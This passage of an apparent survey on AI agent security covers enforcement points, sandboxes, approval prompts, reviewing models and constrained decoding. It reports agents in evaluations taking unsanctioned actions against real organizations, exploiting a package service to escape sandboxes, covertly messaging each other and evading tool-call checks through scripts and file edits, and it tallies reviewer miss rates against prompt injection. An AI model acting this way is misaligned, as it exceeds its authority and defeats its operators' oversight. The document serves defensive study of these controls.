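AGENTCAP's analyzer checks for conflicts between permissions. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran it on a customer-service policy with eight permissions, or 28 pairs, and it found six pairs that an agent could not hold together. It also found no way for an agent to combine access to sensitive data with a channel to the outside.

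The analyzer also found a mistake in the policy that prevented any agent from ever obtaining permission to delete a customer's record. An agent first had to hold certain other permissions, but a ban on certain combinations of permissions made that impossible. Without the analysis, the operator would probably have discovered this only when a legitimate deletion failed.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found a similar conflict in their banking policy and corrected it. The analyzer then classified all 55 pairs of the policy's 11 permissions, nine of them prohibited, and confirmed that an agent could acquire the permissions for each of six declared workflows. It can make the second check only for workflows that the policy's author has declared, so a conflict that affects an undeclared workflow may go unnoticed until a user requests that workflow.

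## Which actions a check can see

Even a correct policy has no effect on an action that never reaches the enforcement point. Suppose the invoice assistant can write and run short programs as well as call `send_money`. An operator puts the rule about recipients in front of the bank's tool server, where it applies to every `send_money` call. If the model writes a program that finds the bank credentials and contacts the bank directly, the payment goes out unchecked. Complete mediation requires a check on both routes, so the operator has to know which routes each check covers.

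Logs can have the same gap. An application's own logs contain only what its components report, and *Agent-Warden* (2026) points out that they may omit what generated scripts do and which programs those scripts start.

### Four places for an enforcement point

A gateway, like the proxy in Uppala's test, sits between the harness and the tool servers. It can read only the tool names and arguments in the requests that pass through it.

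The harness can also check tool calls, and coding agents such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI have permission settings for this. A check in the harness can read the tool's name, the arguments and the context of the session, such as the turn in which the model proposed the payment. It also covers tools that run on the user's machine and never send anything through a gateway.

A policy engine inside the agent's process applies written rules just before a tool runs. Toyoda and colleagues put Progent, FIDES and RTBAS in this group. They say these engines can read the argument values but not the tool's name or the session, but Progent does read the tool's name and uses it to select its rules.

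A program has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, whenever it opens a file, starts another program or uses the network. On Linux, developers can attach a check to these requests with eBPF, which runs small, verified programs inside the kernel without changing the kernel or the monitored application. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that such a check is harder for a compromised agent to tamper with because it runs outside the agent's process. The check can see file paths, network addresses and which program started which, but not which tool or session an operation belongs to. It also picks up activity from unrelated programs on the same machine.

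### Fifteen paths and eight arrangements

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure how much each placement covers. They listed 15 paths by which a model's decision can turn into an effect, based on the routes that actions take in real harnesses. They also listed eight arrangements of checks that operators use. AI models proposed and reviewed candidates for both lists, and the list of paths may be incomplete.

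The researchers predicted one of three outcomes for each path and arrangement. An action is checked if it crosses an enforcement point, prevented if something other than the policy, such as a network filter, blocks it, and bypassed otherwise. The table omits outcomes that depend on how an operator has connected the parts.

| Arrangement | Paths checked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| No enforcement | 0 |
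| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 |
| The same gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1 |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3 |
| The harness's own permissions | 5 |
| The harness's own permissions and a gateway | 5 |
| Policy engine inside the process | 5 |
| Kernel | 13 |

Five paths pass through no enforcement point except the kernel, so an operator can't cover them by combining a gateway, harness permissions and a policy engine. That combination only gives the checks more information about actions they already covered. The kernel can't observe a tool that runs entirely within the harness's memory, but the harness can check it.

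Existing products are mostly at the narrow end. When Toyoda and colleagues sorted deployed systems into the eight arrangements, gateways were the largest group. The researchers found only one system to test as a kernel-level control, ActPlane (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

### Testing with real controls

To test whether real products match this analysis, Toyoda and colleagues set up all eight arrangements and ran the same 15 actions in each. They replayed the actions from a script through a real harness, without a language model, so that every run was identical. Before each run, guardscope attempted an action that the policy had to deny, and started the run only if the check denied the action and logged the denial. Without this step, a check that was still starting up would have looked like a gap in coverage.

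guardscope checked each product's own log against the record of a separate sensor in the kernel. If a product reported that it had denied an action, the sensor's record had to show that the action never took place.

The plain gateway checked only the tool calls that the harness sent over HTTP. Harness permissions and a gateway together checked all seven tool-call actions, but the other eight actions, such as writing files and opening network connections, took effect without a check.

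In the kernel run, ActPlane checked seven of the 15 actions. It allowed six and, for the seventh, killed the program as it started. It did not check the other eight, which were all seven tool calls and one network message. A kernel check examines only the kinds of events its developers have attached it to, and ActPlane had a documented gap for that kind of message. The 13 paths in the table are therefore the most a kernel check could cover, and ActPlane covered fewer.

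The two arrangements missed almost entirely different actions, and between them they checked 14 of the 15. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining checks at different layers for this reason, but they did not run these two together.

The 15 actions exercise only four of the 15 paths, so the predictions for the other 11 rest on analysis alone. The plain gateway produced the same counts with a second harness, and five of the arrangements produced the same counts on a second type of processor. ActPlane was harder to deploy, because it loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that the researchers mention trying.

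An action also counts as checked regardless of how good the check's decision was. If a gateway approves every payment, all the payments that pass through it still count as checked.

### Coverage against meaning

A check in the kernel covers the most actions but has the least information about what they mean. Zheng and colleagues found 1,361 rules in the instruction files that 64 software projects give to coding agents, and sorted the rules by what a check would have to know to enforce them.

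| What the check must know | Example | Share of rules |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent reasons or writes | Explain the reasoning before making changes | 17% |
| What a file contains | Prefer one way of declaring a value over another | 38% |
| One event in the operating system | Never send code directly to the main version | 29% |
| Several events and their order | Run all the tests before committing code | 16% |

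ActPlane can enforce the last two kinds, or 45% of the rules. It could not enforce the rule about the invoice's payee, because the account number is inside the message to the bank.

Even the rules that concern files and events seldom specify exactly what to look for. Only 26.4% of the rules outside the first row name all the commands and files involved. To enforce "run all the tests", a check needs the command that runs the tests in that project. ActPlane has an agent translate such rules into precise ones, such as one that kills any attempt to commit code unless the test command has finished successfully. The agent can add rules while it works, but it can't weaken those loaded before it started.

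Zheng and colleagues tested 38 translated rules on 190 recorded coding sessions, of which 114 broke a rule. Some broke it openly through a tool call, and others from within a script or a file that looked harmless. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. Three checks at the tool call, one of them based on FIDES, detected between 34% and 40%, and almost none of those hidden in harmless-looking files. All the systems did about equally well on the open violations.

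This test of ActPlane deliberately included indirect actions, so it confirms that checks at the tool call miss them but doesn't measure how often real agents take them. ActPlane also interfered wrongly in 18 of the 76 sessions that had followed the rules, almost always because the translated rule was too broad, so wider coverage doesn't make the rules easier to write.

A second test used 361 workplace tasks that an agent could complete only by doing something unsafe, such as leaking passwords or tampering with financial records. Without ActPlane, the agent did so in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of these (74%). In the other 28, the harm was in a message, in the content of a file or inside a separate service, none of which ActPlane could observe. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks in which the agent had acted safely without it.

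ActPlane added little computing overhead. It slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9% with 32 rules loaded, and a demanding compilation job by less than 8.4% with 100 rules.

*AgentKernel* (2026) proposes a way to use both kinds of information. A tool can pass an inspection of its arguments and then do something else when it runs. The kernel can't tell whether a file write follows from sound reasoning or from a corrupted entry in the agent's memory. *AgentKernel* therefore evaluates the request first, taking into account who is asking and where the data came from. It uses the result to compute a list of permitted system operations, which it loads into the kernel before the tool starts. If the request was to read one invoice, for instance, the list could leave out network connections, and the tool could not open one even if its code were malicious.

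### Sandboxes and blocked networks

A sandbox makes certain actions impossible instead of evaluating each one, as a check does. It is an isolated environment, often a virtual computer, in which the agent's programs can reach only certain files and services. Operators often also deny network access by default and allow connections only to approved destinations.

In the guardscope runs, blocking direct network access stopped two actions that had escaped the plain gateway, and the kernel sensor confirmed that neither took place. Nobody had to write a rule about those particular actions or judge their purpose. Blocking an effect that an agent never needs is simpler and more dependable than checking for it. If the invoice assistant's programs can't connect to the bank, the assistant can pay only through the `send_money` tool, where the rule about recipients applies.

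A blocked program usually gets an uninformative error, and the model may try the same thing another way. Zheng and colleagues measured this effect by running ActPlane with its explanations removed. ActPlane still detected nearly as many violations, but the agent then complied in only 31.4% of the detected cases, compared with 97.7% with explanations.

Sandboxes also need exceptions, because most agents have to reach something outside. Each exception gives the agent authority, and the sandbox doesn't check how the agent uses it. Two incidents in July 2026 began with such exceptions.

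### Internet access that was too broad

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a simulated hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It put the agents in sandboxes but gave them open internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous activity, to measure the most the models could do.

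According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had allowed the network connections, and no agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. The agents were trying to complete their assigned task, so there was no attacker's text for a label to track. In some runs, an error in the instructions led them to believe that no legitimate solution existed, but similar behavior also occurred in runs without the error.

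AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behavior began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. For these exercises, AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions as they happen. Staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

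Finer control will probably require more than a list of approved sites. An agent allowed to download tools from a code-sharing site can often submit code there too, and both actions use the same address. To permit downloads but refuse submissions, a check has to read the request, as a gateway does.

### Isolation that failed

OpenAI's incident also took place during internal hacking evaluations, but there the agents defeated the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Their sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could reach an internal service that fetched software packages from the internet.

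OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service and used them to escape. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI did not intend to release. The evaluation ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products.

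Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls the OpenAI case a containment failure and the AISI case an authority failure. The two need different remedies. Stronger containment would not have helped AISI, because its agents used access that it had left open. A narrower written permission would not by itself have fixed the flaws in OpenAI's package service.

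The OpenAI case has elements of both. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate left messages for one another in the package service. According to OpenAI's technical report, they did this with shared credentials that the company had given them, and at first without exploiting any flaw. That part was an excess of authority. When one agent tried to connect to the network directly, the default denial of network access blocked it as designed. The agent then got out through the package service, which the rule on direct connections did not cover.

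The incident also shows that a repair does little if it closes only the route someone has already noticed. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the package service. It took the service offline, blocked the vulnerable functions and withdrew the shared credentials from new work. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had used another flaw to get back on the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity that led it to discover the break-in until 19 July, although one of its teams had seen an agent with disallowed internet access in late May.

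### What OpenAI says it has changed

OpenAI's technical report concludes that no single control should be assumed to be fully robust, and that each security goal needs several independent ones. It lists these changes to its research systems:

- Outbound connections go only to a restricted set of approved destinations. High-risk work gets no internet access, either directly or through another service, apart from a controlled cache for specific needs.
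- High-risk code runs in virtual machines behind two separate network barriers, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure.
- Services that a sandbox can still reach are being isolated, restricted or replaced.
- Technical controls stop a program from changing its own network limits.
- More monitoring looks for attempts to get around these limits, and staff are getting tools to stop evaluations quickly.

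The second and third changes are the most relevant to the July failure. If the package service is compromised again, an agent should still face a barrier that the service doesn't control. This protection depends on the barriers being independent, since a flaw in a shared component could defeat both.

OpenAI went further in October, when it said it would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline environments it built and an exercise in which its strongest models attacked them. The findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI used the findings to strengthen its defenses before it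 resumed training, but they also make it hard to treat any sandbox as a finished barrier against models this capable.

OpenAI's most recent account, from 18 November, puts more weight on watching what models do inside the sandbox. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), which covers the same account, adds that work stops automatically if monitoring detects a model reaching the internet, and that staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. In July, eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to the break-in, so a fast stop will help only if monitoring detects the problem much sooner.

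## Approval of actions by people and by reviewing models

Fixed rules aren't enough to judge every action. AGENTCAP and FIDES, for example, can block a first payment to a new supplier even when the account is genuine. Many systems handle such cases by asking the user for approval, and some now ask a second model instead. People and models both make mistakes, and several studies from 2026 measure how often.

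### The permission prompt

A permission prompt asks the user to allow or refuse a tool call before the harness runs it. For the invoice, the prompt would show the recipient and the amount of the payment. A user who compared the account number with the one saved for the supplier would catch the fraud.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode that works this way. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, this mode asks before most actions that edit files, use the network or run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Shell commands are harder to judge than a payment because the prompt shows the command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that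 user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of those reports and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some reports involving both.

If the harness can undo a command, a reviewer can also approve or block it after it has run. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests approval systems in a harness that rolls back any command the reviewer blocks. Rollback can work for changes to local files, but it can't recall a payment that has reached the bank.

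### Approval fatigue

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that people pay less attention to a warning after seeing it many times. Security researchers call this approval fatigue. Users of coding agents are prone to it because the agents may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole task. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading.

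These two figures are weaker evidence than they look. If nearly all commands are harmless, a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Rejecting a plan also differs from rejecting a command, because the option on the screen is to keep planning and tell Claude what to change, so many of the rejections may be requests for edits.

Users' settings are better evidence that people tire of approval prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program without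 review.

People who turn off approval prompts can still supervise the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often, but also interrupted the agent more often.

Code review, a related task, provides field evidence of declining scrutiny. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. The typical submission did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

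The agents' code may have improved during the seven months of the study, in which case some of the extra approvals were deserved. Comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most, which Yu and colleagues read as a sign of habit. But better code would also need fewer comments, so the data are consistent with both explanations.

### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic tested people's attention directly and published the results in August 2026, a week before it made auto mode the default on most of its paid plans. In auto mode, a reviewing model decides whether to approve actions in place of the user.

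A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, whether or not the tester approved it. Auto mode judged the same commands.

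The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, so the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers as a second check after the model would have helped very little, because they stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed (about 5%).

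Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not say whether the planted command was timed at random. If it wasn't, some of the decline could come from testers who click quickly and so reach 50 prompts sooner. Fatigue also can't fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them even early on.

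The 13.6% may not hold for all users. Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that did well in it. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code or data at risk, so a developer working on a company's live database might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual.

The 89% figure is also limited because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, so they didn't test how auto mode handles doubtful cases. Anthropic reports no false block rate for this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The study supports the claim that auto mode is better than users approving actions inattentively, but doesn't show that it is better than careful review. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

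Data from real use shows the same pattern but is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. However, a model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

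### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature in March as a research preview. It is now the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Claude Code handles each proposed action in a fixed order:

1. It applies the user's and the organization's fixed rules. A deny rule blocks a matching action, an ask rule sends it to the user, and an allow rule lets it run. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
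2. It approves actions that only read, along with edits to files in the working folder. There are exceptions, such as edits to protected files.
3. It sends almost everything else to the reviewing model, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the model blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. The harness removes the agent's explanations and tool results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent therefore can't argue for its action, and hostile text in a file or web page can't reach the reviewer directly. Including the removed material also made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent exceeds what the user authorized while trying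 to help.

The drawback is that the reviewer can't trace where a value came from. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. In an invoice assistant built this way, the reviewer would receive the request to pay and the proposed account number but not the email, so it couldn't distinguish a new supplier's account from the attacker's unless the user had named the account.

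The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning, under instructions to lean toward blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, where the model reasons in writing and can reverse the verdict. Most actions pass the first stage, so this saves time and money.

### Hard denials and the return to manual approval

The reviewing model applies written rules in order of precedence, as Anthropic describes in its configuration guide. Hard denials come first, and no user request can override them. The built-in hard denial blocks sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Soft denials block destructive actions unless a listed exception or an explicit request overrides them. For example, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but asking it to "force-push this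 branch" does.

A hard denial is not guaranteed to block an action, because a model has to recognize that the action falls under it. A deny rule in the settings is a deterministic check that runs before the model, but it matches commands as written, so a differently written command with the same effect may get past it. Users can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the reviewer will apply it. That limit can be lost if the harness shortens a long conversation and drops the message.

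The reviewer gives heavy weight to the user's words because they count as authorization. *Ajar* (2026) measured this by accident while checking its method for testing auto mode. When the researchers put their instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they presented. Auto mode therefore has the same weakness as ToolFence when the user's request contains an attacker's text.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. These limits keep an agent from trying variations until one passes. They also give the final decision to a person who may no longer be following the work. When no user is present, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues.

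### Error rates from March and August

In its March article, Anthropic measured the two stages on three sets of actions. The first came from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The second contained overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterward. The third contained artificial attempts to send out sensitive data.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
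|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | False block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had approved the action. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the model treated this as permission for a force-push. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried changing the model's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

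Anthropic later had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had withheld. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The miss rate for the shared and withheld attacks combined fell from 12% to 7%.

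The withheld set matters most, because Anthropic couldn't have tuned the reviewer to attacks it had never received. The 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures and the combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic received.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox and triggers a review only when it asks to do something outside. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer is a second Codex agent that receives the conversation and the relevant tool results, and can run read-only checks. It therefore has more evidence than Claude Code's reviewer, but is also more exposed to text an attacker may have written.

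Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of auto-review with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found another way to proceed, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. In manual mode, all 720 would have interrupted someone, which is why OpenAI says that Codex stops for approval roughly 200 times less often with auto-review.

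Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox, slightly more than the 97% of prompts that Claude Code's users approve. Neither rate measures how well the reviewer judged. To test Auto-review's judgment, Trębacz and colleagues used artificial dangerous cases, in which it denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. They also found cases in which it could be misled, and they warn that it can't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

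Auto-review ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, the same limit as auto mode, or after ten denials within the last 50 reviews.

Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested auto mode and Auto-review against prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Auto mode contributed little to the Claude result, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. Auto-review made a larger measurable difference, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and no reviewer.

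Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation of the zero success rate for attacks, but the next independent test contradicted it. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) describes attacks by the researcher Johann Rehberger that succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of every five runs. The samples are too small to give a general rate, but they show that it isn't zero.

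### Where the 81% miss rate comes from

The best-known criticism of auto mode comes from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), who reported a miss rate of 81% in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old files. The requests varied in how precisely they named their targets, and permitted targets appeared alongside similar forbidden ones. For instance, a request to cancel "the stale jobs" might match a colleague's jobs.

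Claude Code attempted 253 actions that would change something. By the benchmark's rules, 142 were unauthorized, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81.0%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorized actions (19.8%).

Of the 115 misses, 51 were edits to files in the working folder. Auto mode approves these without sending them to the reviewing model, because users can inspect and reverse them later. But in this test, some of those files recorded the state of the jobs and stored objects. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited the record directly. These edits are another case of actions that pass through no enforcement point. This gap matters for any project that controls live systems through files.

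The model missed 64 of the 91 actions it did review (70.3%), still about four times the 17% that Anthropic measured in March. Ji and colleagues stress that the two rates aren't directly comparable, because they placed all of their own requests near the limit of what the user had authorized. Anthropic's 52 cases came from real work, and someone had noticed each one, so the sample probably left out subtler cases.

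In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks in November on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, whose reviewers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of unauthorized actions, respectively. But 132 of the 143 unauthorized actions broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files without saying whose, and the benchmark permitted deleting only the user's own.

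Ji and colleagues said their labels mechanically applied the limits in each request. The later analysis makes that hard to accept for most of the unauthorized actions. The 81% figure is therefore a poor measure of how well the model applies rules it has been given, though it is still a fair warning to users who don't state their limits.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated the permitted scope, such as the owner and the environment. The reviewers judged the same recorded actions again.

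| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False block rate, original request | False block rate, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The original miss rates differ slightly from those in the first run because the reviewers' answers vary. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions. This variation is much smaller than the improvement from stating the scope, which reduced both kinds of error. When the agents themselves received the sentence stating the scope and repeated the tasks, none of them attempted an unauthorized action in 384 runs.

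A stronger reviewing model did not help in the same way. Codex and Qwen Code missed at least as many actions with it as without it. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Once the scope was explicit, access to tool results reduced the miss rate from 9% to 2% in one test given to several models. The reduction was largest for jobs cancelled by number, because only an earlier tool result shows who owns the job. Claude Code withholds this evidence from its reviewer to keep out hostile text.

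Codex's reviewer had a different problem. When the scope was stated, it rated 76 of the 84 unauthorized actions as poorly authorized but still approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed limited.

Reviewers achieved these results under ideal conditions, because the added sentences came from the benchmark's own answers. Users rarely write such complete limits, and nobody has yet tested what happens when they write partial or wrong ones.

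### Using labels to ask less often

A system can also prompt users less often by requesting approval only when fixed rules can't establish that an action is safe. Data labels make this possible. RTBAS, for example, uses them and requires the user to confirm only the calls that violate its policy.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* introduces two measures of how much an agent depends on such approvals. Let τᵢ be the agent's run on task i, and let v(τᵢ) be the number of times the run needs a person's agreement. The human-approval load is the total over all the tasks the agent completes:

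load = Σ v(τᵢ), taken over the completed tasks

Completion within k approvals, written TCR@k, is the share of all n tasks that the agent completes with at most k approvals each:

TCR@k = (number of completed tasks with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n

TCR@0 is the completion rate when the agent works alone, while TCR@∞ is the ordinary completion rate, with unlimited help. The paper points out that earlier studies compared secure agents at TCR@0 with undefended agents at TCR@∞, which made security appear to lower completion rates more than it did.

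The paper's agent, PRUDENTIA, is built on FIDES. To reduce the number of approvals, PRUDENTIA shows its planning model the labels and policies and requires the model to justify reading any hidden untrusted text. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes the data's label from untrusted to trusted.

Suppose a colleague emails the user a list of ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without the user's endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten actions. The task then adds ten approvals to the load and counts as completed within k approvals only if k is at least 10. If the user endorses the email first, the context stays trusted and the agent can complete the list without asking again. The endorsement is then the only approval added to the load, and the task counts as completed for any k of at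 least 1.

If the agent only needs to summarize the email, asking for an endorsement is unnecessary because reading the email triggers no approvals. PRUDENTIA lets the model choose whether to ask for an endorsement, while fixed code decides when an action needs approval.

A single endorsement is also riskier than a single approval. If an attacker has added an eleventh item to the list, endorsing the email also authorizes that item. In the invoice case, a user who endorsed the forged email would mark the attacker's account number as trusted. Users may consider one question more carefully than ten, but they have to read the whole email and anticipate what the agent could do with it.

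On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, with OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, PRUDENTIA required 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed 73.2% of the tasks, compared with 75.7% for FIDES. PRUDENTIA therefore required roughly one approval for every four completed tasks, while FIDES required one for every two.

That is the best case. With the o3-mini model, most of the reduction came from FIDES itself:

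| Agent with o3-mini | Human-approval load | Completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Simple tracking | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

No people took part in these tests. The approval load assumes that a user would approve every policy violation in a successful run, and the security result assumes that a user would refuse every action caused by an injection. Anthropic's testers fell far short of refusing every such action. The labels protect only against attacks, so an operator who wants a person to catch the model's own mistakes still needs other approval prompts.

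Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but nobody has measured whether people then catch more of the dangerous actions. The 17% that testers blocked early in a session suggests that the content of the prompts may matter as much as their number. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* proposes showing users the labels and the origin of the data, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing whether an action can be undone. For the invoice, such a prompt could warn that the account number came from an email, that the user has never paid that account and that the bank may not be able to reverse the transfer.

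## Restricting which tokens the model can produce

People and reviewing models both let some bad actions through. Constrained decoding works earlier, while the model is still writing the tool call. At each step, software works out which tokens could still lead to an acceptable output and blocks the rest. If the recipient field accepts only accounts from a list, the model can't write the attacker's account number there.

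Developers mostly use the technique for reliability, because a harness can't run a call that it can't parse. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is common in commercial services, including OpenAI's. FIDES relies on it to restrict an isolated model's answers to a fixed type.

### Three accounts and a mask

Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one according to those probabilities. For constrained decoding, the developer also supplies a grammar, a set of rules that defines every acceptable output. Let s be the text so far, and let V(s) be the set of tokens that can follow s in at least one acceptable output. If p is the model's own probability, the software picks the next token t using q instead:

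q(t | s) = p(t | s) / Σ p(u | s), summed over all u in V(s), if t ∈ V(s)

q(t | s) = 0 otherwise

Setting the other tokens to zero is called masking. The division rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the user has three saved accounts, DE-11, DE-27 and FR-40, and the attacker's email has steered the model toward a different account, FR-99. The model writes each account as two tokens. The probabilities in this example are invented.

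| Text so far | Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | DE | 20% | 20% |
| (empty) | FR | 80% | 80% |
| DE | 11 | 60% | 75% |
| DE | 27 | 20% | 25% |
| DE | anything else | 20% | 0% |
| FR | 40 | 5% | 100% |
| FR | 99 | 95% | 0% |

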